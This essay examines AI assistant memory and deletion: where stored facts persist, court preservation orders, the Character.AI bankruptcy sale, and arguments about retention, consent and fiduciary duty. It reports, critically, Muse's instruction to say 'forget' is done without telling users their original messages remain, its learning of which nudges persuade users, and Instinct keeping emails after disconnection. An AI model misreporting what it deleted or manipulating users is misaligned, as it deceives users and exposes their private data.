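Suppose a user checks her Muse files, finds the page about her friend and tells Muse to forget it. Muse could stop mentioning the friend, delete the page, or delete both the page and the messages it was based on. The user probably wants every copy deleted, but an assistant could answer "Done" after doing much less.

### Seven places to delete from

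A fact someone tells an assistant can be stored in at least seven places, and a "delete" button may remove it from only one.

| Where the fact is | What removes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The visible message | Deleting the chat | The user may not realise it is still there |
| A saved memory | Deleting the entry | The assistant may save the fact again from an old chat |
| The inferred profile | Rewriting the profile without the deleted source | A conclusion can outlast the facts that led to it |
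| The search index | Removing the copy kept for searching | The copy can outlast the connection to the account it came from |
| Backups | Waiting for the provider to erase them | It takes time, and a court can forbid it |
| Training data | Taking the text out before the next training run | Models that have already learned from it don't change |
| Other people's copies | Asking each person | Nobody has to agree |

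A provider has completely deleted a fact when it has removed the fact, and any derived data that would still reveal it, from every copy the provider controls. The definition excludes other people's copies because a provider can't recall an email its recipient has already read.

Profiles are probably the hardest records to remove information from. If an assistant has inferred "User may be pregnant" from conversations about a pharmacy trip, a diving refund and a week of dinners, the user can delete all three conversations and still leave the inference in her profile. She would then also be unable to see where it came from. To prevent this, the provider would have to record which sources support each line of the profile and rewrite the line when a source is deleted.

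Backups mostly delay deletion. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Jackson (2026), in *Google Left AI Surveillance Switched On in Your Gmail*, reports that Google holds Gemini chats for 72 hours even when the user has turned history off. If a human reviewer has already taken a chat for review, Google can keep it for up to three years after the user deletes it. Google detaches these chats from the user's account, but a chat that mentions the user's employer and sister may still reveal who the user is.

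Training is different because a model doesn't store its training text in a file that someone can open. One sentence among trillions usually leaves no trace anyone could find, though models sometimes repeat rare passages word for word. Deleting the sentence later doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. The *Privacy Policy* (2026) of Instinct, a startup that makes a personal agent, lets users opt out of future training, but the company may keep using models it has already trained on their information.

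A test from outside, like the one by Jarin and colleagues, can't show which of these places supplied the details that survived deletion.

### Muse and the word "forget"

Meta told TIME that users control what Muse knows about them and can always tell it to "forget" specific things. But TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information. Muse's internal instructions include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible", and tell it not to present this as a failure to erase something.

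A user who has just been told that Muse has forgotten something has no reason to scroll up and look for the original message, though Meta could say that it isn't hiding anything because the message is still visible. For a woman planning to leave her partner, that message is also the copy he is most likely to find. Some people who say "forget it" only want Muse to stop bringing something up, and a warning each time would be tedious. But Muse could answer honestly in one sentence by saying that it has removed its own note and asking whether the user wants to delete the message as well.

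Deleting a memory may also leave behind what Muse inferred from it. Muse's instructions direct it to infer goals that users haven't stated and to learn which prompts work on them. They give the example of a note that a user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. Suppose Muse learned this from a month of late-night messages about a divorce, and the user then asks it to forget the divorce. The note doesn't mention the divorce, so Muse could easily leave it in place. If Muse had also passed on a lesson about late-night nudges to improve Meta's product, with the user's name removed, nobody could trace the lesson back to the user to withdraw it. The lesson probably couldn't hurt the user by then, but Meta would still be benefiting from the messages about the divorce.

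### Emails that outlasted the connection

Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later, it summarised her emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) dates this to 21 August 2026 and reports that, by Vo's account, the connection was off and Instinct was using copies it had kept for later searches. The newest stored email reportedly dated from before the disconnection, so there is no good evidence that Instinct was still reading her Gmail.

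Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* reports that when Vo asked the agent about this, it replied that it stored the emails in plain text. This is weak evidence of how the company stores email, because a language model can be confidently wrong about the system it runs on. The summaries are much better evidence that copies existed.

Another tester, Peter Yang, reported that Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records when he asked. He said the team later added a setting for deleting external data. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously. It revised its privacy policy on 26 August, but withdrawing access to Google and deleting what Instinct has already collected from Google are still separate steps. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, gave the same warning in October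 but linked to Vo's post, so this isn't independent confirmation.

ChatGPT has a similar rule for disconnected apps, and it can be useful. Someone who changes email provider may still want the assistant to know their frequent-flyer number. But an archive of a whole inbox holds much more than a few useful details, including emails from people who never dealt with Instinct. Most people who press "disconnect" are trying to get the assistant out of their email. The disconnect screen could ask whether to erase the copies, with "yes" already selected.

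### When a court stops the deleting

A court can order a company to keep data that users ask it to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced for its users.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not the versions for large organisations and universities. If someone had deleted a chat about depression that June, it would have disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI would have kept a copy in a separate system for a small legal and security team. OpenAI objected that the demand was sweeping and conflicted with its promises to users. The news organisations also had reason to worry that people who used a chatbot to get around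 a paywall might delete the conversation. But the order took away the protection of deletion from millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required the company to keep what it had already set aside, such as an American user's deleted chat from June, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving output from accounts associated with about 90 web domains, most of them news sites.

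The two sides also disagreed about how many stored conversations the news organisations could search. The Decoder reported that OpenAI offered 20 million and the Times wanted 120 million. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from an earlier period than the deleted chats.

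### One person's chats as evidence

An individual is more likely to lose control of a record through their own legal troubles than through a copyright case. A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The number is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

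A teenager known as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by saying that a million-dollar settlement ought to make him happy. One of R.K.C.'s lawyers said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

Conversations with AI assistants generally lack the protection that covers what people tell a lawyer, doctor or therapist. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes the case of Bradley Heppner, whom prosecutors had charged with securities fraud. In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Heppner to hand over notes on his legal defence that he had drafted with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Using a chatbot isn't the same as consulting a lawyer, though many people would have expected notes on a legal defence to be private.

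OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The count excludes cases in which police find the conversations on a suspect's phone and cases that OpenAI reports on its own initiative.

OpenAI probably protected a woman in Florida by reporting a user to the FBI. The user, Darren Zhou, had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend. Police identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. If OpenAI had kept nothing between conversations, it might have struggled to tell a repeated plan from a single angry outburst, so strict deletion could sometimes endanger other people.

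### When the provider goes bankrupt

A provider can also sell the record. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, friends and therapists, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its app and its users' chats were among the things it had to sell.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that Character.AI's draft sale contract left out all nine conditions that state attorneys general had requested early on for handling user data. On 14 November, the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million and needed a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on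 moving chats without further consent*, Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that Character.AI also tried to keep the bidder's backer, Octave Advisors, secret until the judge made it reveal the name.

Forty-two attorneys general then asked the court to reject the sale, which they said would cover more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their objections. The data linked each chat to a profile and included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general also pointed out that Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information.

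According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million but won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Character.ai changed the terms to exclude these before the auction ended. Adults' chats will move with the platform if the court approves the deal at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

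Excluding minors is a real concession, but it may not protect everyone who wrote to the chatbots as a child. A fourteen-year-old who gave a false birth date may count as an adult, and so may someone who wrote at sixteen and has since turned eighteen.

Character.AI says this isn't a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users need their chat histories. Many users would probably be upset to lose characters they have talked to for years. But the company could meet that need by transferring only the chats of users who agree and deleting the rest after a few months. The winning bid comes to roughly $1.70 per adult US account, including the brand, the apps and the AI models. At such prices, a promise not to sell users' data gives them little protection if it ends when the company does.

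US bankruptcy law gives consumers some protection. Before a company can sell personal data contrary to its own privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to examine the effect on consumers and must hold a hearing. The court can still approve the sale after the hearing.

### Advertising and training

The provider can make money from the record without selling it, by using it to choose advertisements or to train its next model. It can change its policy on either use while it still holds the old conversations.

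Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems covers Muse but not its other AI features. Since December 2025, Instagram's privacy policy has let Meta use people's interactions with those other features to personalise ads, according to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). Meta also collects what other people tell these features about a user. If a woman asks Instagram's assistant about moving to another town and then starts seeing ads for removal vans on the family tablet, her partner could become suspicious without opening any of her chats.

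OpenAI's position is harder to establish. Somantix Ledger (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had dropped a sentence saying it did not use personal data for targeted advertising, and that it now uses data this way across different services. But the newsletter relies partly on language models to compare policies, and warns that it may misread them.

Users usually have to opt out if they don't want their data used for training. Anthropic used to train on Claude conversations only if users opted in, but since 25 September 2025 it may do so unless they opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Instinct also requires users to opt out, and even then it may train on material flagged for safety review. It does not use data that comes directly from Google's email, calendar and documents for training or advertising. Google's rules for outside developers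 restrict these uses, so a user's emails may have better protection than what they type to the agent.

Providers can point out that users agreed to all this. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which the company might disclose her prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). Whatever the legal merits, few people could have predicted when they signed up what they would tell ChatGPT three years later.

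### The case for forgetting

Better security or stricter contracts could reduce these practical dangers. The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argued in his 2009 book *Delete* that perfect memory would do harm even without them.

For most of history, he wrote, people forgot by default because remembering took effort. Cheap storage and good search reversed this, and keeping information is now easier than choosing what to discard. He thought the change would hurt people in two ways. It gives power to whoever holds the old information, and people will say less if they know that a stranger may judge their words in ten years. It also interferes with how people change. Memories normally fade as someone outgrows an old opinion or gets over a quarrel, but a digital record shows the old self as vividly as the present one.

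One of his examples was Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist in his sixties. In 2006, a US border guard searched for Feldmar's name online, found an article in which Feldmar had mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s, and refused to let him in.

An assistant could cause similar trouble between friends. Suppose a user is about to have coffee with a friend she hasn't seen for years, and her assistant reminds her that he lied to her about money in 2026. She had forgotten the lie and might have been happier not remembering it.

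But human forgetting isn't always kind. People forget favours as well as injuries, and they tend to misremember quarrels to their own advantage. If a controlling husband insists that he never said something, a record can show his wife that she isn't imagining it. Forgetting may also be one-sided, since her bank, her employer and her husband may all keep their own files.

Mayer-Schönberger's remedy was to have people set an expiry date when they save information. Nobody can know in advance how long a fact will be useful, so he allowed people to change the date later. He cared more about making them stop and think than about getting the date exactly right. Making people stop and think would be harder with an assistant, which saves most of its memories without asking.

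### The case for total recall

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, spent years recording his life for a project called MyLifeBits. He stored his papers, photographs, emails and web pages, recorded some phone calls, and wore a small camera that took pictures automatically. This practice became known as lifelogging. In *Total Recall* (2009), Bell and his colleague Jim Gemmell argued that a complete digital memory would improve people's health, work and learning.

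Their best argument is that nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter. A headache in March may seem unimportant until a doctor asks in November when the headaches began. If storage costs almost nothing, it seems sensible to keep everything. Some people benefit a great deal from a record. In a single-patient study, Emma Berry and colleagues reported in 2007 that a woman with severe memory loss could recall many more events after regularly looking at pictures from a camera like Bell's than after reading a written diary.

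Storage is cheap, but keeping a record has other drawbacks, as R.K.C. found when the companies he had sued obtained his chats. Bell meant a lifelog to be a private archive under its owner's control, but an assistant's record usually sits on a company's servers, and the assistant may bring things up unprompted.

Bell's argument supports being able to look things up, and much of Mayer-Schönberger's concerns old facts resurfacing when nobody looked for them. An archive that the user can search, but that the assistant doesn't draw on by itself, would address a good part of both arguments. It would not protect the record from subpoenas or from a partner who has the password, and in those cases the amount stored matters.

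### What a time limit changes

Suppose an assistant picks up five sensitive facts a week from a user's messages and connected accounts. This is an invented rate, and a high one compared with the saved memories that researchers have counted. If the assistant keeps everything, after three years it has:

5 × 52 × 3 = 780 facts

If it erases each fact after 90 days, the number on file levels off at:

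5 × 90/7 ≈ 64 facts

A 30-day limit would reduce the number to about 21. Anyone who gained access once, such as a hacker, a buyer or a lawyer with a court order, would then find about 8% of what they would have found without the limit.

The limit gives much less protection against someone who keeps coming back. A partner who opens the account every two months would still see all 780 facts over the three years, because each fact is kept for longer than the gap between visits. The calculation also assumes that the assistant deletes every copy of an expired fact. If it deletes the note about an antidepressant after 90 days but has already written "has a history of depression" into a profile, the deletion gives the user very little protection.

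### Five rules and four hard cases

A provider could keep facts until the user deletes them, which is roughly what most do now. It could erase everything after a fixed time, such as 90 days, or erase sensitive facts sooner than the rest. It could keep a fact only for a purpose the user has agreed to, and erase it when the purpose ends. Or it could keep only what the user asks it to remember. The table assumes each rule applies to transcripts and profiles as well as saved memories.

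| Rule | Chronic illness | Ended relationship | Survivor who needs evidence | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep until deleted | Works | The user has to find and delete everything | Keeps the evidence, perhaps where the abuser can read it | Exposes years of chats |
| Fixed expiry | Loses old but vital facts | Works | Loses the early incidents | Leaves little to hand over |
| Shorter expiry for sensitive facts | Loses medical facts first | Depends on what counts as sensitive | Loses the violence first | Removes helpful facts along with harmful ones |
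| Stated purpose | Works | Works once somebody ends the purpose | Works, but the label could alert the abuser | Limits what exists |
| On request | Works for what the user thinks to save | Works | Misses incidents that seemed minor | Leaves the least to hand over |

A man with epilepsy who once had a bad reaction to a drug may need his assistant to know this in ten years. A 90-day limit would erase it, and a shorter limit for sensitive facts would erase it even sooner, although that rule sounds the most protective. He does better if he agrees to let the assistant keep what it needs to help manage his epilepsy. The assistant could then remember the drug reaction and his seizures but couldn't mention either to his landlord. If it kept facts only on request, it would still have the drug reaction, but he might not think to save a mild symptom that later matters.

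The end of a relationship calls for almost the opposite. A woman who has asked her assistant for advice about her boyfriend for two years may not want it to suggest his favourite restaurant after they break up. If it keeps everything until she deletes it, she has to reread what it recorded about the relationship to remove it. A fixed expiry spares her this. A shorter expiry for sensitive facts might not, because a list of such facts based on EU law would include her sex life but not the couple's arguments. Under the purpose rule, somebody has to notice that the purpose has ended, and she may prefer to tell the assistant than have it guess.

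A survivor of abuse has the hardest choice, because entries that can help her in court can also endanger her if her partner reads them. Time limits erase the early incidents first, and a court may need those to see the pattern. Saving incidents only on request misses those that happen before she recognises the abuse. Keeping everything preserves the evidence but leaves it within her partner's reach, and even a folder labelled "evidence" could endanger her if he saw it. No retention rule can replace a copy he can't reach. Once she has one, ideally made with an advocate's help, she can remove the entries from the assistant.

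Keeping fewer records usually protects the user in a lawsuit, but sometimes the user needs them. An employee who claims that a manager bullied her may need notes from last year. Once she expects a lawsuit, she also can't let relevant messages expire, because US federal courts can penalise a party who should have preserved electronic information and lost it by failing to take reasonable steps. Users therefore need a way to pause automatic deletion, and the pause should cover only material relevant to the dispute.

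The purpose rule handles these cases best overall, but a provider could easily defeat it by choosing a vague purpose. Instinct's policy, for example, lets the company use certain information to "provide, develop, and improve the Services". Nothing would expire under a purpose that broad. "Help me manage my epilepsy" is narrow enough for the man with epilepsy to say when it no longer applies and to tell that a message to his landlord is unrelated.

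Most facts will never have such a purpose, so a provider would need another rule for them. It could erase facts such as restaurant preferences and old travel plans after 90 days unless the user asks to keep them. Some users would be annoyed at having to repeat themselves. A monthly list of what is about to expire would help them, but it should be optional because an abuse survivor's partner could read it too.

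## The argument for total access, premise by premise

People who want an assistant to remember everything see little sense in erasing a restaurant preference after 90 days. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Big Technology that even the best human assistant can't remember every word a person has ever said or read all their email, but that AI will. The Independent reported that he was looking forward to AI that remembers "every detail of your entire life". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) describes a similar ambition held by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who envisions a future in which everyone has an all-knowing agent that tries to improve every part of their life.

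A defender of total access could argue for it like this:

1. An assistant helps its user more the more it knows.
2. The information is the user's to share.
3. The user has agreed to share it.
4. The assistant serves the user.
5. Safeguards can contain the remaining risks.

So an assistant may read all of a user's accounts and history, keep what it learns indefinitely, and use it for any task.

Giving an assistant access to personal data has real benefits. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Muse look through his inbox. It found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply that he helped edit, and sent it. He was somewhat nervous about handing over his data, but less than three weeks after Muse's launch he thought personal agents would probably change the world. That was enough time to benefit from the assistant's access, but not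 to learn what can happen to a record of his data over ten years.

People with disabilities may gain more. Suppose a blind man's insurance website doesn't work with his screen reader, so he gives a neighbour his password and she reads his medical claims aloud. If an agent could fill in the forms, his neighbour would no longer need to know about his health. Total access could therefore give him more privacy from the people around him. Someone with a failing memory might likewise ask an assistant what they would otherwise have to ask a relative several times a day.

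### An assistant helps more the more it knows

Even some critics of today's agents accept this premise. In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) write that an agent can act more effectively for its user when it has more data and context.

Decision theory seems to support them. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average:

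average, over everything you might learn, of the best expected result once you know it ≥ best expected result without knowing it

The reason is that someone who learns a useless fact can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

But language models are poor at ignoring irrelevant facts. In Liu and Ding's tests, a model answered fewer factual questions correctly when its prompt contained stored preferences, and in CIMemories, GPT-5 leaked more information as its memory filled with facts the task didn't need. A stored fact can also harm the user, because it may reach a partner, a court or a company that buys the record.

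Whether a fact is worth keeping depends on both its possible uses and the harm it could do:

yearly value = (chance that it helps × size of the benefit) − (chance of exposure × size of the harm)

Suppose a user's penicillin allergy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering this year, and remembering it would then be worth $50,000 to her. The expected benefit is $50. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone obtains her record, and exposure of the allergy would cost her $10, the expected harm is one cent. If remembering an affair she had ten years ago has a 1 in 100 chance of making an answer worth $20 more to her, the expected benefit is 20 cents. If exposure of the affair would cost her $20,000, the expected harm at the same risk is $20. These numbers are invented, but they show how an assistant's memory of one fact can be worth the risk to a user when its memory of another is not.

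Gordon Bell would reply that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, but the assistant could still find the email about the allergy in the user's mailbox. It would need a stored note mainly for facts it might not think to look for or would not have time to search for.

### The information is the user's to share

Adults can tell other people about their own illnesses, debts and love affairs, and it would be odd to forbid them from telling an assistant. But inboxes and message histories also contain other people's secrets, and a user can't consent on behalf of a friend who had an abortion. This premise therefore supports access to what concerns only the user, which is much less than total access.

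### The user has agreed

Users choose which apps to connect to Muse and what it may do in each, so Meta can fairly say they have agreed to something. Richards and Hartzog (2022) argue in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* that this kind of agreement protects people very little. American law lets companies do largely what they like with personal data if they disclose it in a notice and offer some choice. Hardly anyone reads the notices, and companies can design the choices to get the answers they want. People also tend to keep the default, which gives the company that sets it a good deal of influence over the outcome.

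The GDPR sets a higher standard for consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a box the company has already ticked doesn't count as consent. By this standard, a user who never touches a training setting hasn't consented to training, although the company may have another legal ground for it.

Many users also don't know what they are agreeing to. Surveys that Khan and Pozen cite in *Symposium* suggested that more than two thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it classified their interests and traits. Those surveys are old, and people who connect their inbox to an agent presumably realise that it will read their email, but they may not foresee what it will do next. Matt Robb chose "always allow" himself and still didn't expect Muse to give a stranger his address. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent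 might also accept a website's terms and conditions without asking the user. She could then have "agreed" to dozens of contracts that nobody has read.

Inferences are even harder to consent to, because the user has to agree before anyone knows what the assistant will infer. An assistant with 147 stored facts, the average in CIMemories, has 10,731 possible pairs of facts and 518,665 sets of three. Most reveal nothing, but three ordinary errands were enough to suggest a pregnancy. The user could approve each of the 147 facts without knowing what they reveal together.

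People sometimes give valid consent without knowing exactly how their data will be used. The half million volunteers in UK Biobank gave samples and health data for research that nobody had yet designed. But they agreed only to health research, and the project has outside ethical oversight, lets them withdraw, and doesn't use what it learns about them to plan their week or influence what they buy.

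A user can similarly consent to open-ended inference for a limited purpose, such as finding patterns in her migraines. The assistant's findings might surprise her, but they would be the kind of findings she asked for. Consenting to any inference, for any purpose, at any future time comes close to giving up the right to decide.

### The assistant serves the user

The instructions that TIME found tell Muse to infer unspoken goals, learn which nudges work, and "strengthen your relationship" with the user, partly by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases. Another line reads "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, Muse must never refer to itself as "AI". Muse also analyses the day's conversations every night.

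Meta defends Muse's memory as part of being a helpful assistant and says users stay in control. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs said the company wants users to be able to see the files Muse writes. Meta deserves credit for that openness, though many users may not know the files exist.

People often want to be nudged. A user who has told Muse she wants to run before work may be glad of a message at 10 PM suggesting that she put her shoes by the door. Acting on a goal that Muse has only inferred is riskier. If Muse infers from her messages that she wants to leave her husband, and begins suggesting flats to rent, it may have misread her wishes, or it may have correctly inferred something she wasn't ready to face.

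Knowing when a person is easiest to persuade is also useful to anyone selling something. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Muse had no advertising but that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta earned a commission when Muse recommended a sofa, it would have a financial interest in which sofa Muse chose and when it raised the subject. TIME found no case of Muse nudging anyone for Meta's benefit, but a user would have trouble telling such a nudge from a helpful one.

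Amazon already has a conflict of this kind. Its Alexa for Shopping agent draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products. Genasci Smith and colleagues say customers aren't told how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether its recommendations favour the customer or Amazon's profits.

Memory creates a conflict of interest even without advertising or commissions. Big Technology described ChatGPT's memory as a potential "moat" for OpenAI, meaning a barrier to competitors. A user with five years of memories in one assistant may stay with it even if another is better. Her provider therefore benefits from keeping everything, including facts that are no longer useful to her.

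### A legal duty of loyalty

The best-known remedy for such conflicts is legal. A fiduciary manages something valuable for a person who trusts them, and owes that person loyalty and care. Balkin (2014), a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* that personal information can be one of these valuable things. Doctors, lawyers and accountants already have duties not to use what clients tell them against those clients. Balkin proposed similar duties for some online companies, even if they promised nothing in their terms of service.

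He thought such duties could survive a free-speech challenge under the US Constitution, because a lawyer has no general right to reveal a client's secrets. Courts might also make it harder for the government to get information from a company with these duties. In a later essay, summarised in *Fiduciaries* (2020), he argued that the duties should follow the data to whoever receives it. That would matter a great deal to users of a company like Character.AI, because their chats may soon have a new owner.

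Richards and Hartzog tried to work out what loyalty would require. It sometimes means obedience, as when a lawyer follows a client's instructions despite thinking them unwise. In other relationships it means acting in someone's best interests, as when the trustee of a teenage orphan's money refuses to buy a sports car. They favour the best-interests version for technology companies, because most users know far less than the companies and have far less power. They would prohibit companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. The duty would extend only as far as the user's exposure, so a company whose assistant had total access would owe the most.

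The two versions differ when a user says, "Read everything and never forget any of it." An obedient assistant would comply, while one that acted in her best interests might refuse to store her passwords or the details of her affair, which could be wise or just patronising. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) suggests that a fiduciary assistant should act more like a trusted adviser than a moral authority. It could explain the benefits and risks of letting it remember something, then usually let her decide.

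Khan and Pozen attacked the whole idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), warning that it could make people complacent about the power of large platforms and distract from stronger regulation. Their central objection was that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as advertisers are the only paying customers, the company has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also thought the comparison with doctors and lawyers was poor, because Facebook mainly provides a communications network and doesn't need people's intimate data to do so.

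In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that the conflict between legal duties doesn't exist. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, directors who deliberately ignored that duty could be personally liable, even if they had made money for shareholders. Financial firms already owe their clients similar duties.

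Tuch seems to be right about the law, but a company can be legally bound to its users and still have strong reasons to cheat them. Cheating would also be hard to catch. If an agent books a hotel that pays the agent's maker a commission, the user may never see a cheaper one, and her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, such as monitoring them and designing their incentives, may not work on AI agents that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed and scale.

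Khan and Pozen's comparison with doctors is weaker against personal agents than it was against Facebook. An agent gives individual advice and needs some private information to do its job. Many users also pay for their agents, which gives providers some reason to please them. Meta instructs Muse to behave like someone who knows and cares about the user, which invites the kind of trust that fiduciary law exists to protect. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the way an AI system speaks and presents itself can create fiduciary duties for the company that deploys it.

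Genasci Smith and colleagues write that American courts probably won't impose the duty on their own, so it would take legislation or regulation. They propose placing it on developers and deployers, since software has no money to pay damages, and starting with fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent and get informed consent before using what the agent learned for anything other than carrying out the user's instructions. They would need that consent to train models, which Meta now does with Muse conversations unless the user opts out.

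Senator Mark Warner introduced a broader bill, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a bargain in which large platforms would have to admit agents that users have authorised, and the agents would owe those users duties that nobody could waive. Among other things, an agent couldn't keep user data for advertising or behavioural profiling. The bill was before a Senate committee when the firm wrote. According to a summary from Warner's office, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the June draft would still let providers earn money from affiliate links if they didn't put their own interests above the user's. That exception would be difficult to police, for the same reason as the hotel commission.

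A duty of loyalty could make it much safer for users to trust a provider, but it would not make total access safe for other people. For example, an assistant perfectly loyal to a jealous husband would help him keep a better file on his wife.

### A doctor, a lawyer and a live-in secretary

People have always had confidants who knew a great deal about them, so extensive knowledge can't be objectionable in itself. A live-in secretary comes closest to total access, because she may open the post, pay the bills and overhear arguments at dinner. Zuckerberg could say that Muse offers everyone what only the rich used to have.

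| Confidant | What they know | What they may use it for | What happens when the relationship ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The patient's health and habits, and some family history | Mainly the patient's care | The notes remain, in confidence |
| Lawyer | The client's case, including facts that look bad | The client's case | The duty of confidence continues |
| Live-in secretary | Letters, money, visitors and quarrels | The employer's affairs | The secretary leaves and gradually forgets |
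| Assistant with total access | All of these, with exact copies | Any task | The provider may keep or sell the record |

Few people object to doctors and lawyers keeping detailed files for years. But a doctor doesn't normally see a patient's bank statements, and a lawyer handling a house purchase has no reason to read the buyer's personal letters. Both also have duties that limit how they can profit from what they learn. A lawyer who trades shares using a client's secret breaks the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

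The secretary has fewer formal limits, and indiscreet secretaries have certainly harmed their employers. Still, she works for one household, can't recite ten years of letters, and knows that her employer can dismiss her. Altman presents an AI assistant's perfect recall as an improvement on human assistants. It is better for finding an old contract, but the benefit is less clear for someone who would like the household to forget a bad year.

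Most employers would be alarmed to find that their secretary kept notes on when they were easiest to persuade and sent the notes, with names removed, to an agency that supplied secretaries to four million other homes. They might be less alarmed if the agency had clearly told them about this and they had asked for help with their habits. So the comparison supports giving an assistant wide knowledge, but on terms much closer to a good secretary's than to most consumer software's.

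### If the record is part of the mind

A philosophical argument might justify a closer relationship with an AI assistant than anyone has with a secretary. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and part of his mind is in the notebook.

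"The Extended Mind," by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, but not that every useful object is. Its example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on his notebook constantly, can consult it easily, and trusts what he reads in it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were less certain that this was necessary. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it.

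If an assistant's record can be part of a user's mind, some parts of it qualify more than others. A note that the user asked for and consults every day is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. But researchers who examined some of ChatGPT's saved memories found that it had written nearly all of them without being asked, and users can't read all of the newer profile it keeps of them. A hidden conclusion that a user "tends to withdraw when under pressure" is more like somebody else's opinion of her.

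The argument does give strong reasons to protect the parts of an assistant's memory that qualify as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook would then be closer to injuring him than to ordinary theft. A provider might do a similar injury to a dependent user by deleting his stored memories, or by locking him out because his card had expired.

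This supports giving the user secure access to his own record, and perhaps letting him keep as much as he likes, but it counts heavily against letting the provider hold that record. Few people would let a company store part of their brain if the company could change the terms, study which suggestions worked on that part, and sell it in a bankruptcy. A defender could answer that Otto might leave his notebook in a bank's safe-deposit box. That is fair if the bank can't open the box, which is roughly what Meta promises with its encrypted version of Muse.

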